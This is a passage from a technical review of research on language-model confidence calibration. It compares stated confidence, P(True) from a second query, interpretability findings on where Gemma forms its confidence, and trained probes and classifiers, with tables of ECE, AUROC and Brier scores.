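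The paper's title overstates the evidence. The model states its confidence after the reasoning, so low confidence can't trigger a self-check earlier in the same response. More likely, a difficult problem leads to both the self-check and the low confidence, or the self-check itself leads the model to state lower confidence. The change in behaviour must come through the weights, which produce both the reasoning and the stated confidence.

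One experiment trained the model on randomly assigned labels. This model wrote 49 fewer tokens per response than the one trained on accurate labels, which removes most of the added length, and its accuracy was 2.1 points lower. Accurate labels therefore seem to matter for the extra checking. But its ECE was roughly 0.11, only about 0.05 higher than with accurate labels and around half that of the untrained model. Labels with no information about the individual question were enough to produce much of the improvement in calibration, presumably because training on them made the model state very high confidence less often.

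Supervised training of this kind doesn't always transfer, either. Wang and colleagues found that AUROC on general questions fell from 65.7 to 61.2 percent after CalibSFT alone and rose again only after reinforcement learning.

Jang and colleagues also asked the model for its confidence before its reasoning. After training, the model solved fewer GSM8K problems than it had before, and accuracy dropped sharply when they removed a penalty that kept its reasoning close to the original model's. As in CoCA's confidence-only epoch, the training did not reward correct answers.

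## Confidence asked for in a second query

Asking for confidence in a second query can't disturb the model's reasoning, because the model has already finished its answer. This method also needs no training, so anyone who can prompt a model can use it.

### The forms it takes

To compute P(True), the score from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a program reads the token probabilities of the two possible replies. If the model gives a probability of 0.65 to "true" and 0.05 to "false", with the rest spread over other words, the confidence is

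P(True) = 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.05) = 0.93

Some versions leave out the division and use the probability of "true" directly. Either way, the score can take any value, whereas models that write their confidence tend to reuse a few round numbers. For commercial models that don't provide token probabilities, the follow-up prompt can ask for a percentage or for a verbal category such as "somewhat high", which a program converts to a number.

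The new prompt can leave out the reasoning trace. This makes the prompt shorter but removes evidence that, as Yoon and colleagues found, helps keep a reasoning model calibrated.

The prompt can also contain any answer, including one the model would have rejected or one that another model wrote. This allows a consistency check that isn't possible with a single response, since a model's confidences in four mutually exclusive options should add up to 1.

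### One stage or two

*Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), by Katherine Tian and colleagues, compared one-stage prompts, where the model gives its answer and confidence in the same reply, with two-stage prompts, where it answers first and is then asked how confident it is. The paper's main finding, which concerns stated confidence in general, was that for models trained on human feedback, stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned to their answers, often with about half the expected calibration error (ECE).

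Later work has qualified this advantage. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned SimpleQA into a four-option test and had four models answer 1,000 questions, each with a single digit and no reasoning. In a second query, each model saw the question, the options and its previous answer, and chose one of ten confidence levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The researchers compared these ratings with the token probability of the chosen option, both raw and after temperature scaling, which divides the model's internal scores by a constant, fitted here on 1,000 other questions.

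| Model | ECE, second query | ECE, raw token probability | ECE, scaled token probability | AUROC, second query | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The second query has a lower ECE than the raw token probabilities for three of the four models, in line with the 2023 result. But adjusting the probabilities with a single fitted constant reverses the comparison. The token probabilities are also better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A similar correction lowered the ECE of the second-query ratings to 0.03 or less but could not improve their ranking of the answers. Their AUROC is so close to 0.5 that the corrected ratings are little better than a constant forecast of the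 model's accuracy.

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) compared one-stage and two-stage confidence on 99 TriviaQA questions. DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave a short answer with a confidence, then in a second call gave the probability that this answer was true. The researchers also asked each question three more times and used the share of new answers that matched the original as another confidence score.

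| Model | Confidence | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | with the answer | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.956 |
| | second query | 0.132 | 0.133 | 0.920 |
| | agreement of three samples | 0.057 | 0.064 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | with the answer | 0.049 | 0.048 | 0.937 |
| | second query | 0.061 | 0.075 | 0.959 |
| | agreement of three samples | 0.148 | 0.144 | 0.790 |

The second query clearly made DeepSeek's stated confidence less accurate. The average confidence it produced was 0.78, although 91 percent of the answers were right, and its Brier score is worse than the 0.083 of a constant forecast. For Sonnet, the two numbers are about equally good. The differences in AUROC mean little because the models made only nine and eight errors. With eight errors, moving one from the bottom of the ranking to the top changes the AUROC by 0.125.

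### Judging an answer presented as its own

A second query can continue the original conversation, leaving the answer in the model's own turn, or quote the answer in a new message from the user. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* that this choice has a large effect.

They tested six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Each had a base version, which has only been pretrained on text, and an instruction-tuned version. They ran the instruction-tuned models both with plain text and with the chat format, which marks where the user's and assistant's turns begin.

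Instruction tuning did most of the damage to calibration. When the researchers read the confidence directly from the probability of the answer's letter on MMLU, the average ECE was 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the instruction-tuned models on plain text. The chat format raised it to 0.22. They then asked for confidence explicitly, in each of the four options in turn:

| Model and prompt | ECE, P(True) | ECE, percentage | ECE, verbal category | Brier score, P(True) |
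|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Instruction-tuned, plain text | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Instruction-tuned, answer in the assistant's turn | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Instruction-tuned, answer in the user's turn | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

Instruction tuning made all three kinds of confidence worse for all six models. The chat format had a less consistent effect. With the answer in the assistant's turn, the format raised the ECE of P(True) for three models and lowered it for the other three.

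Moving the same answer from the assistant's turn to the user's turn lowered the average confidence by 0.16 for P(True), 0.18 for percentages and 0.27 for verbal categories. The models were still too confident, because their confidences in the four options added up to between 135 and 243 percent on average, depending on the method, compared with 198 to 315 percent in the assistant's turn. Since exactly one option in four is right, always giving a confidence of 0.25 would produce an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.19. On average, P(True) has a better Brier score than that only for the base models.

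Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the effect an ownership bias. They point out that sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user, would instead favor the user's answers. In their explanation, the model treats having written an answer as a sign that it was confident in it.

That inference would often be reasonable. If a model gets 70 percent of questions right, an answer it chose has a 0.7 chance of being right, whereas one picked at random from four options has a 0.25 chance. But on MMLU the researchers put every option, right or wrong, in the assistant's turn, so the inference was bound to mislead. The MMLU results therefore probably overstate the harm in ordinary use.

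The paper's tests without answer options are fairer because they use answers that it describes as self-generated. P(True) was still higher in the assistant's turn, by 0.20 on GSM8K, 0.09 on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and 0.08 on an open-ended version of MMLU. ECE was also higher, by 0.14, 0.07 and 0.06 respectively. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias on multiple-choice MMLU, with confidence higher by 0.08 to 0.22 depending on the method.

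The position of the answer may not explain the whole gap, since the wording changed too. For percentages and verbal categories, the prompt says "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other. Kumaran and colleagues' second query mixes the two conditions by quoting the answer in a new prompt but labeling it as the model's previous answer. Nobody has yet tested whether the answer's position or the wording matters more.

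Quoting the answer as the user's is an easy improvement for anyone who uses a second query. It may lower some confidences more than others, since some wrong options got almost no confidence when placed in the user's turn but up to 0.6 in the assistant's. However, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured calibration and average confidence but not AUROC, so the effect on ranking is uncertain. The fix can't be used when the model writes its confidence in the same response as the answer, because the answer is then always in the model's own turn.

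### Whether the rating predicts what the model does

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether confidence predicts when a model declines to answer. They asked the same 1,000 questions again with a fifth option, and told the model to choose it if it saw no clearly correct answer. GPT-4o chose it 56.6 percent of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 63.7 to 69.1 percent.

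The scaled token probability from the first round predicted these decisions well. GPT-4o was about equally likely to answer or abstain when that probability was 0.77. The second-query rating improved the prediction for all four models, even after the researchers controlled for the token probability and the question's difficulty and topic. It raised pseudo-R², a measure of how well a regression fits yes-or-no decisions, by 0.035 to 0.064. For comparison, GPT-4o's pseudo-R² with the token probability and the controls was 0.153.

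So the rating helps predict what the model will do, although it barely separates right answers from wrong ones. This may be because it partly measures the model's readiness to commit to an answer, which also affects abstention. For applications that depend on whether an answer is right, the rating's link to the model's behavior isn't evidence that the rating is accurate.

The causal evidence mentioned in the paper's title comes from activation steering, in which the researchers added a fixed vector to Gemma 3 27B's hidden states while it ran. Gemma abstained on between 7.0 and 66.5 percent of questions, depending on the vector's direction and strength. The researchers built the vector by contrasting questions where the best option was much more probable than abstaining with questions where the two probabilities were closer. The vector may therefore directly encode a preference for or against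 the abstention option, as well as confidence in the answer. They did not use the second-query rating to build the vector, so the evidence for that rating is only correlational.

In a final experiment, the researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. The models followed the instruction only loosely. When GPT-4o's scaled token probability was 0.8, it abstained half the time even at a threshold of about 46 percent. The second-query rating again helped predict whether the models abstained, but for DeepSeek it added almost no predictive power beyond the token probability.

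### Changing the wording

A confidence score is hard to use if it depends on how someone phrases the request. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked about it again with two other prompts. In one, they asked for the probability that the answer was right, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the other, they asked for the probability that it was wrong and subtracted that from 1.

Rewording the second query changed the scores by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. Between 4 and 9 percent of answers crossed 0.8, so an application that withholds answers scoring below 0.8 would have treated them differently. No wording was best for both models. The first alternative raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944 but lowered Sonnet's from 0.959 to 0.927.

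Some of this variation may be random. Meyer and colleagues didn't report how much the scores change when a model gets the same prompt twice. For DeepSeek they set the sampling temperature to 0, which removes most randomness, so the changes in its scores probably come from the wording. Sonnet ran at its provider's default setting, where repeated calls can give different numbers.

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, found much more stability, but they varied a different part of the prompt, the instruction to answer the question. They tested ten kinds of confidence estimate on 11 models, using ten phrasings of that instruction, and compared confidences only where the answers meant the same thing. On two of their four test sets, SciQ (science questions) and PopQA (questions about both well-known and obscure subjects), the standard deviation across phrasings was 0.05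 and 0.07 for P(True), but only 0.01 and 0.02 for confidence that the model stated itself.

A score that never changes is perfectly stable but useless, so Xia and colleagues also tested whether confidence changes with the answer. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and measured how much the confidence differed between the largest and smallest groups, beyond the variation within the largest. The difference was 0.18 on SciQ and 0.25 on PopQA for P(True), but only 0.03 and 0.07 for stated confidence. Apparently, stated confidence is stable mainly because it hardly depends on which answer the model is judging.

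P(True) also had the higher AUROC, at 0.73 against 0.64 on SciQ and 0.80 against 0.66 on PopQA. This is a good reason to use token probabilities, when they are available, instead of asking for a number. P(True) was still poorly calibrated on PopQA, with an ECE of 0.33, although stated confidence did worse, at 0.61. A threshold on either score is best chosen using the exact prompt and model the application will use.

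### Repeated errors

The second query goes to the same model, so it should be better at catching slips, such as a misread question, than errors caused by wrong facts the model learned. Rereading the question may reveal a misreading, but a wrong fact behind the first answer will probably also lead the model to judge that answer correct.

Repeated errors were common in Meyer and colleagues' small sample. The two models made 17 errors and repeated six of them in all three additional answers. Agreement between samples had such a low AUROC because of these repeated errors, since a model with a false belief can give the same answer every time.

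The second query did better than these repetitions would suggest. Four of DeepSeek's nine errors were repeated in all three new samples. Suppose that the second query couldn't tell those four from right answers but ranked the other five perfectly. Its expected AUROC would be

5/9 + ½ · 4/9 = 0.78

The actual figure was 0.92. For Sonnet, the same calculation gives 0.88, compared with an actual figure of 0.96. The models therefore seem to have given lower confidence to at least some errors that they kept repeating, although with so few errors, part of the difference could be luck.

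But this doesn't make the second query an independent check, because the confidence given with the original answer separated right answers from wrong ones about as well, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94. Kumaran and colleagues likewise found that token probabilities from the first response identified errors better than the later rating did, and that Gemma's hidden states just before it answered partly predicted that rating.

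The second query can be more useful if it gives the model something new to consider. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, P(True) worked better when the model first saw many of its own sampled answers. These samples can reveal an occasional mistake by showing the model plausible alternatives, but not an error that every sample repeats. Mei and colleagues asked models to look for flaws in the reasoning, which helped some models but not all.

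Using a different model as the judge avoids the ownership bias but not all of the shared errors. Ashuach and colleagues found that different models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. A classifier trained on answers already marked right or wrong is arguably more independent, because its training includes information about errors that the original model couldn't detect.

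## When a model forms the confidence it later states

A model asked how confident it is may judge its answer for the first time, or it may retrieve a judgement it formed earlier. If it computes its confidence on request, the position of the request determines what the number can reflect, but if it retrieves an earlier judgement, asking later should change little.

Both processes end in the same number, so telling them apart requires looking inside the model. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They conclude that Gemma gathers its confidence from the answer, stores it at the first position after the answer and retrieves it when asked to state it.

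Gemma first answered TriviaQA questions, typically in a few tokens. In a second run, it saw each question with its answer and chose one of ten confidence classes without any reasoning. It had answered 77.4 percent of the questions correctly, and its ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71. Shortened, and with a sample question, the prompt reads:

```
Question: What is the name for a hare's nest?
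Answer: form
Classify your confidence into one of the following classes ...
Confidence:
```

The experiments focus on two tokens, the newline after "form" and the colon at the end. A token's hidden state depends only on the text up to that token, so the state at the newline can't reflect the request that follows it. If that state controls the rating, the model must have formed something like a confidence before the request.

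### Five ways to interfere with a rating

Each experiment changes Gemma's processing while it runs and measures how the rating changes. Gemma has 62 layers, which update every token's hidden state one after another, so the researchers could also see at which layers each token affects the rating.

To steer the ratings, the researchers averaged the newline's state over 25 answers that Gemma rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average over 25 that it rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the difference should reflect confidence rather than correctness. Adding this difference at the newline on 200 other questions raised the ratings markedly, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect peaked at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon also worked, with the effect peaking at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the newline had no effect.

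Patching tests whether a single hidden state holds enough information to restore a rating. The researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an uninformative average, which dropped high ratings to the lowest class, and then put back one original hidden state at a time. Restoring the newline at layer 25 recovered 24.3 percent of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered nothing (−1.4 percent). If a rating had fallen from 0.85 to 0.05, a recovery of 24.3 percent would bring it back to 0.24. Restoring the final colon in the late layers recovered nearly everything, as expected, because the model computes its rating directly from that state.

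Noising tests whether the model needs a particular hidden state to rate its confidence. The researchers left the answer intact and replaced one hidden state with its average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence questions. Replacing the state at the newline or the final colon partly disrupted the ratings, but replacing it at the token after the newline had no effect.

These results don't show whether the newline stores confidence or only the content of the answer, from which the model could work out its confidence later. To test this, the researchers swapped newline states between questions. Giving a high-rated question the state from a low-rated one lowered its rating, although the question and answer were unchanged. The reverse swap raised low ratings. Swaps between questions with similar ratings had a much smaller directional effect, so the state carries information about confidence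 and not just about a particular answer.

The researchers traced the route by blocking attention between chosen positions. Attention is the mechanism by which one token's state draws on earlier tokens. They used the prompt with ten classes and a much shorter one that asks for a digit from 0 to 9.

| Prompt | Blocked connection | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Short | final colon to question and answer | about 10% |
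| Short | final colon to the token after the newline (control) | about 10% |
| Short | final colon to newline | about 21% |
| Short | newline to answer | about 20% |
| Long | all later tokens to newline | 20% |
| Long | all later tokens to answer | 70% |
| Long | all later tokens except the newline to answer | 40% |

In the short prompt, attention from the newline to the answer mattered most at layers 22 to 28, and attention from the final colon to the newline mattered most at layers 30 to 36. This order is consistent with a judgement that forms at the newline and then moves to the colon. Blocking the colon's direct attention to the question and answer had no more effect than the control.

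Kumaran and colleagues take this last result to rule out computing confidence on request, but it rules out only the version in which the model computes it at the final colon alone. In the long prompt, more than a hundred tokens of instructions lie between the newline and the colon, and the model could evaluate the answer at any of them. When only the newline could attend to the answer, 40 percent of the ratings still changed. Some of these changes may be general disruption from blocking so many connections, but the result suggests that the model normally also uses information that other tokens get from the answer. The researchers call retrieval the dominant process and not the only one.

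The results at the newline also held for Qwen2.5-7B, for a 0-to-100 scale and for maths problems. On MMLU, the swaps worked mainly for raising low ratings.

### Whether the judgement forms during answering

The experiments show a judgement forming before the request, but they don't directly show it forming as Gemma writes its answer. Gemma was given a finished answer in a new prompt, as in the second-query design. The researchers argue that this makes no difference, because the same preceding text always produces the same hidden state. But the preceding text differed slightly, since the first run started with the confidence instructions and the second prompt started with a statement that Gemma would see an answer it had given before.

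Such differences seem to matter. Gemma had also rated each answer in the first run, right after writing it. These ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with those from the second query, so one set accounts for only about 40 percent of the variance in the other. Neither run used random sampling, so the change of prompt probably caused the differences. If both requests retrieved the same stored number, the ratings should have agreed more closely, although the coarse scale and the large share of high ratings would lower the correlation somewhat.

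### More than token probabilities

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma evaluates how well its answer fits the question, in a step separate from producing the answer. The stored judgement seems to be more than a summary of how readily the model produced the answer, which its token probabilities measure. Six summaries of those probabilities, such as their average and minimum, together explained 10 percent of the variance in Gemma's ratings, and adding the newline's state at layer 40 explained another 38 percent. The state at the last token before the answer produces the answer's first token, but steering, patching or noising it had no effect on the rating.

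However, the extra information isn't necessarily about correctness. The average token probability had an AUROC of 0.75 for predicting whether an answer was right, compared with 0.71 for the rating. The newline is more informative about the rating Gemma will give, but part of what it adds may be bias.

Finding information in a hidden state also doesn't prove that the model uses it. The researchers could predict the rating from the token after the newline too, but none of their interventions there had any effect.

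### Ratings that barely depend on the answer

*ADVICE* (2025), by Ki Jung Seo, Sehun Lim and Taeuk Kim, seems to contradict this account. According to Miao and Ungar's summary in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), *ADVICE* identifies "answer-independence" as a driver of overconfidence and proposes fine-tuning as a remedy. Its evidence comes from attention and from gradient attribution, which estimates how much each piece of the input contributed to the output. If stated confidence hardly depends on the answer, it is odd that Gemma gathers it from the answer's tokens.

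Both findings can be true, because a model can read an answer without being able to tell whether it is right or only plausible. The Gemma experiments removed the answer or swapped states between different questions, but never compared two answers to the same question. The newline's state can also draw on the question, so it might mostly encode that the question is familiar and the answer is of a suitable kind. The model could then give "form" and "burrow" the same rating as names for a hare's nest. The newline would still store this judgement, and swapping its state would still change the ratings.

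This reading fits Xia and colleagues' finding that stated confidence differs little between answers to the same question. Stated confidence is unlikely to be completely independent of the answer, though, because blocking access to the answer changed 70 percent of Gemma's ratings. Swapping newline states between a right and a wrong answer to the same question would be a more direct test.

A rating can also lose information at the last step, when the model turns its judgement into a number. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) compares three ways for a model to express uncertainty. In scenarios that called for uncertainty, the model expressed certainty 14 percent of the time when it used words, 27 percent when it could abstain and 80 percent when it gave a number. It tended to write 5, the value for "certain", whatever the scenario. The model could evidently recognise many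 of these scenarios as uncertain, even though it rated them as certain.

### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar looked for this kind of loss in versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In one prompt they asked the model only to solve a problem, and in another they asked only how confident it was that it could solve the problem. They recorded the hidden state at the end of each prompt, so their results concern confidence before the model writes an answer.

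For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a weighted sum of the values in the hidden state predicted how often the model would solve a question over 50 attempts, with a correlation of 0.80. A second weighted sum predicted the confidence the model would state. The cosine similarity between the two sets of weights, which would be 1 if they pointed in the same direction and 0 if they were perpendicular, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. The model therefore has information about its chance of success, but the confidence it states mostly reflects something else. Miao and Ungar call this a readout failure rather than a lack of knowledge.

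Perpendicular directions can still give related readings, because the values in a hidden state are correlated. Miao and Ungar checked for this by searching several directions at once for the most strongly correlated pair of readings. The highest correlation in any layer was 0.40, or 16 percent shared variance, so the link is weak.

They then used the accuracy signal to correct the stated confidence. A probe estimated the model's chance of answering each question correctly, and steering pushed the stated number towards that estimate. On the MATH benchmark, ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama, from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen. The corrected number gets all its information about accuracy from the probe, so the improvement mainly shows that the confidence direction controls what the model writes. That direction came from prompts that told the model to be more or less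 cautious. It may therefore represent how confident the model has been told to sound, which would help explain why it has so little to do with accuracy.

Miao and Ungar also found that the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned when the prompt asked only for a confidence (cosine similarity up to 0.26), but opposed when it asked for a solution as well (down to −0.63). They call this the "Reasoning Contamination Effect" and recommend asking for the confidence in a separate pass. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) starts from a similar hypothesis, that performing a task can distort a model's estimate of its performance. It has the model predict how many of ten questions it can answer, without answering them.

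The name is misleading, though, because the hidden states come from the end of the prompt, before the model has done any reasoning. The joint prompt also asks for the confidence before the solution. The comparison shows what happens when the model is about to solve the problem, so it is no evidence against stating confidence after reasoning. It is more relevant to CoCA, but Miao and Ungar didn't study models trained to state their confidence.

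### What training changes

If a model already has the information but fails to express it, training should be able to improve its stated confidence without changing much else. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same reward as RLCR and placing the confidence at the end of the response. On factual questions, accuracy rose from 34.5 to 35.8 percent, while ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. A model that always stated 35.8 percent confidence, with the same accuracy, would have a Brier score of 0.230, so the trained model did more than lower its stated confidence. The size of the gain depends on the test. In the paper's other evaluations, ECE after training was between 0.036 and 0.133.

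The researchers converted the hidden states at the confidence number into probabilities for each digit at each layer. Before training, most of the probability ended up on high digits for both right and wrong answers. After training, it ended up on low digits for many wrong answers, and the change was concentrated in the late layers. The researchers also compared the model's predictions before and after training, token by token. The predictions changed far more at the confidence digit than at a typical reasoning token, and hardly changed at the word "Confidence" before the digit.

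The overall arrangement of the hidden states at that position stayed almost the same. Guo and colleagues conclude that training sharpened a signal the model already had and made the model better at turning it into a number. But their similarity measure compares the whole arrangement, so it could miss a small change that strongly affects confidence. They also trained a second model to write a marker at uncertain points in its reasoning. Its weights changed about as much as the first model's, but its late-layer states clearly changed.

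Even when a model's hidden states carry information about whether its answer is right, training may not get that information into its stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a negative result from a preregistered experiment on Gemma 3 4B. Before fine-tuning, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554 on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, while a probe on its hidden states at the last token of the answer reached 0.837. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each training question and fine-tuned the model to state the share that were right. The AUROC of its stated confidence fell to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57.2 to 49.6 percent.

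He blames a filter in the plan, which kept a training question only if the model's most common answer to it was right. Nearly all the remaining examples had a confidence label of 95 percent, so the model had almost no examples of low confidence to learn from. When he reran the experiment without the filter, AUROC rose to 0.774, and a control with shuffled labels stayed at 0.501. This supports his explanation, but the rerun was unplanned and used one model and one random seed.

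Even then, the model almost always stated a confidence of either 5 or 95 percent. Answers it rated at 5 percent were right 22.3 percent of the time, and those it rated at 95 percent were right 77.1 percent of the time, which gives an ECE of about 0.18. Accuracy again dropped by more than seven points. Cacioli trained the model on the answer as well as the confidence, so the fine-tuning changed more than the final step of turning the signal into a number.

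### Consequences for placement

These studies suggest that it matters most whether the request for confidence comes before or after the answer. Once the answer exists, the model can use a judgement that forms as the answer ends, whether it states its confidence in the same response or in reply to a second query. The two methods can still differ in how the model converts that judgement into a number, which may be why Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues changed the stated confidence so much by moving the same answer from the assistant's turn to the user's.

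A confidence score written before the answer has to rely on signals about the question, such as the one Miao and Ungar found at the end of the prompt. Training may be especially useful for these scores, since their untrained models made little use of this signal when stating a confidence.

Most of this evidence comes from short answers, where the judgement has an obvious place to form. Kumaran and colleagues also tested a reasoning model, Magistral Small, on TriviaQA, with reasoning traces of up to 1,024 tokens. At the newline after the response, patching and swapping still affected the model's confidence, but noising had no effect. Information about the rating increased along the trace, and the trace's last token held about as much as the newline did. The model could apparently get its confidence from the trace when noise made the newline unusable.

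Guo and colleagues found something similar in their trained model. Replacing the hidden state at the confidence digit had almost no effect, while replacing one at a random point in the reasoning usually had a larger effect. They treat this as only suggestive because they replaced just one token's state at a time.

A long solution to a maths problem could differ from both cases. It may contain several candidate answers and an error thousands of tokens before the end, and the model may judge each step, revise that judgement, or lose track of it. Intervening at single positions can't distinguish these possibilities if the same information exists in many places. Changing the model's internal states across whole passages of the solution, and comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem, would show more about what the stated confidence depends on.

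## Confidence from a trained head or a separate classifier

A model's hidden states can hold information about its chance of success that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Miao and Ungar found such information in the hidden states at the end of the question, and Cacioli found it at the end of the answer. A confidence head uses this information directly and is trained on answers that a program or a person has marked right or wrong.

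### Heads that read only the question

The head in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* estimates P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer, from the question alone. To make the training data, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right and 10 were wrong, the training set included 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know".

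All 30 copies look the same to the head, so it has to give them the same number p. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the total penalty for the question is

−20 ln p − 10 ln(1 − p)

This is smallest at p = 20/30, or 0.67. The head therefore learns the model's success rate on the question, which CoCA's group target also estimates.

Kadavath and colleagues also tried to train the model to state this number as text, as a multiple of 10 percent. Early experiments showed no major gains, so they kept the head. The head produces a score at every token, and they use the score at the last token.

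A linear probe does the same job more simply. It leaves the model's weights frozen and learns one weight for each value in the hidden state, which comes to a few thousand for a model with 7 billion parameters. *No Answer Needed* (Iván Vicente Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, 2025) uses linear probes to predict from the question whether a model will answer correctly. Because a linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the values in the hidden state, it misses information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

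### Heads that read the answer too

The probe that Damani and colleagues compare with RLCR is also linear, but it reads the hidden state after the response, which reflects the question, the reasoning and the answer. For a response with correctness c (1 or 0), the loss for an output f is

−c ln f − (1 − c) ln(1 − f)

Unlike copies of one question, different responses can get different scores, so the head can learn the chance that a particular answer is right.

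Letting training change the hidden states gives the confidence predictor more capacity. According to Li and colleagues, *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), by Sanyam Kapoor and colleagues, adds an uncertainty head and fine-tunes it with LoRA. LoRA keeps the original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to some of the large ones. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8, that means training about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The added matrices can be off while the model answers and on while it judges the answer, so the answers stay the same.

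*Do Language Models know what they know?*, a post on the forum of the AI company Nous Research, describes a variant in which a program loads the adapter after the model answers. The program then shows the model the question and answer again and compares the probabilities of two reply letters. In a preliminary test on one model, with about 20,000 training examples, this method was not substantially better than the baselines.

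The option that needs the most compute is a second full model that reads the text of the question and the response. Damani and colleagues train two such classifiers from Qwen2.5-7B, one with the cross-entropy loss above and one with the squared error (f − c)². Both losses are proper, but with a sigmoid output, the squared error corrects extreme mistakes much more slowly. If the classifier gives 0.99 to a wrong answer, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the sigmoid's input is 0.99, while the slope of the squared error is 2 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.02.

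| Design | What training changes | What it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | a few thousand new weights | the model's hidden state, after the question or after the answer |
| Head with an adapter | a small head and the adapter weights | the question and the answer |
| Separate classifier | all the weights of a second model | the text of the question, with or without the response |

### Comparison with RLCR

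Damani and colleagues used the heads to assess answers from their RLVR model. The table also includes answer probability, which is the average probability the RLVR model gave to the tokens of its answer. This measure needs no extra training.

| Training data | Confidence | AUROC | AUROC, other tests | Brier score | Brier score, other tests | ECE | ECE, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
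| HotpotQA | cross-entropy classifier | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| | squared-error classifier | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| | linear probe | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| | answer probability | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| | RLCR | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Maths | cross-entropy classifier | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
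| | squared-error classifier | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| | linear probe | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| | answer probability | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| | RLCR | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

On HotpotQA, the classifiers come close to RLCR. The AUROCs are 0.66 and 0.69, each with a margin of error of 0.04, so the difference could be due to chance. The linear probe adds almost nothing. Its Brier score is 0.24, and stating 63 percent confidence for every answer, which is the RLVR model's accuracy, would score slightly better. Answer probability ranks the answers at least as well as RLCR does, but its values are far too high.

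On maths, the classifiers separate right answers from wrong ones much better than plain RLCR does. SFT+RLCR, which first learns from DeepSeek-R1's analyses how to check solutions, does about as well as the classifiers, with an AUROC of 0.78.

RLCR leads on the unfamiliar tests by a large margin after training on HotpotQA, but only slightly after training on maths. With maths training, RLCR and the squared-error classifier have the same Brier score, and their ECEs differ by only 0.02.

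The averages also hide how erratic the heads are. These are the ECEs on each unfamiliar test after training on HotpotQA:

| Test | RLVR accuracy (%) | Cross-entropy classifier | Squared-error classifier | Linear probe | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12.4 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| TriviaQA | 62.2 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| CommonsenseQA | 90.8 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
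| GPQA | 39.5 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Math500 | 38.6 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| GSM8K | 80.1 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

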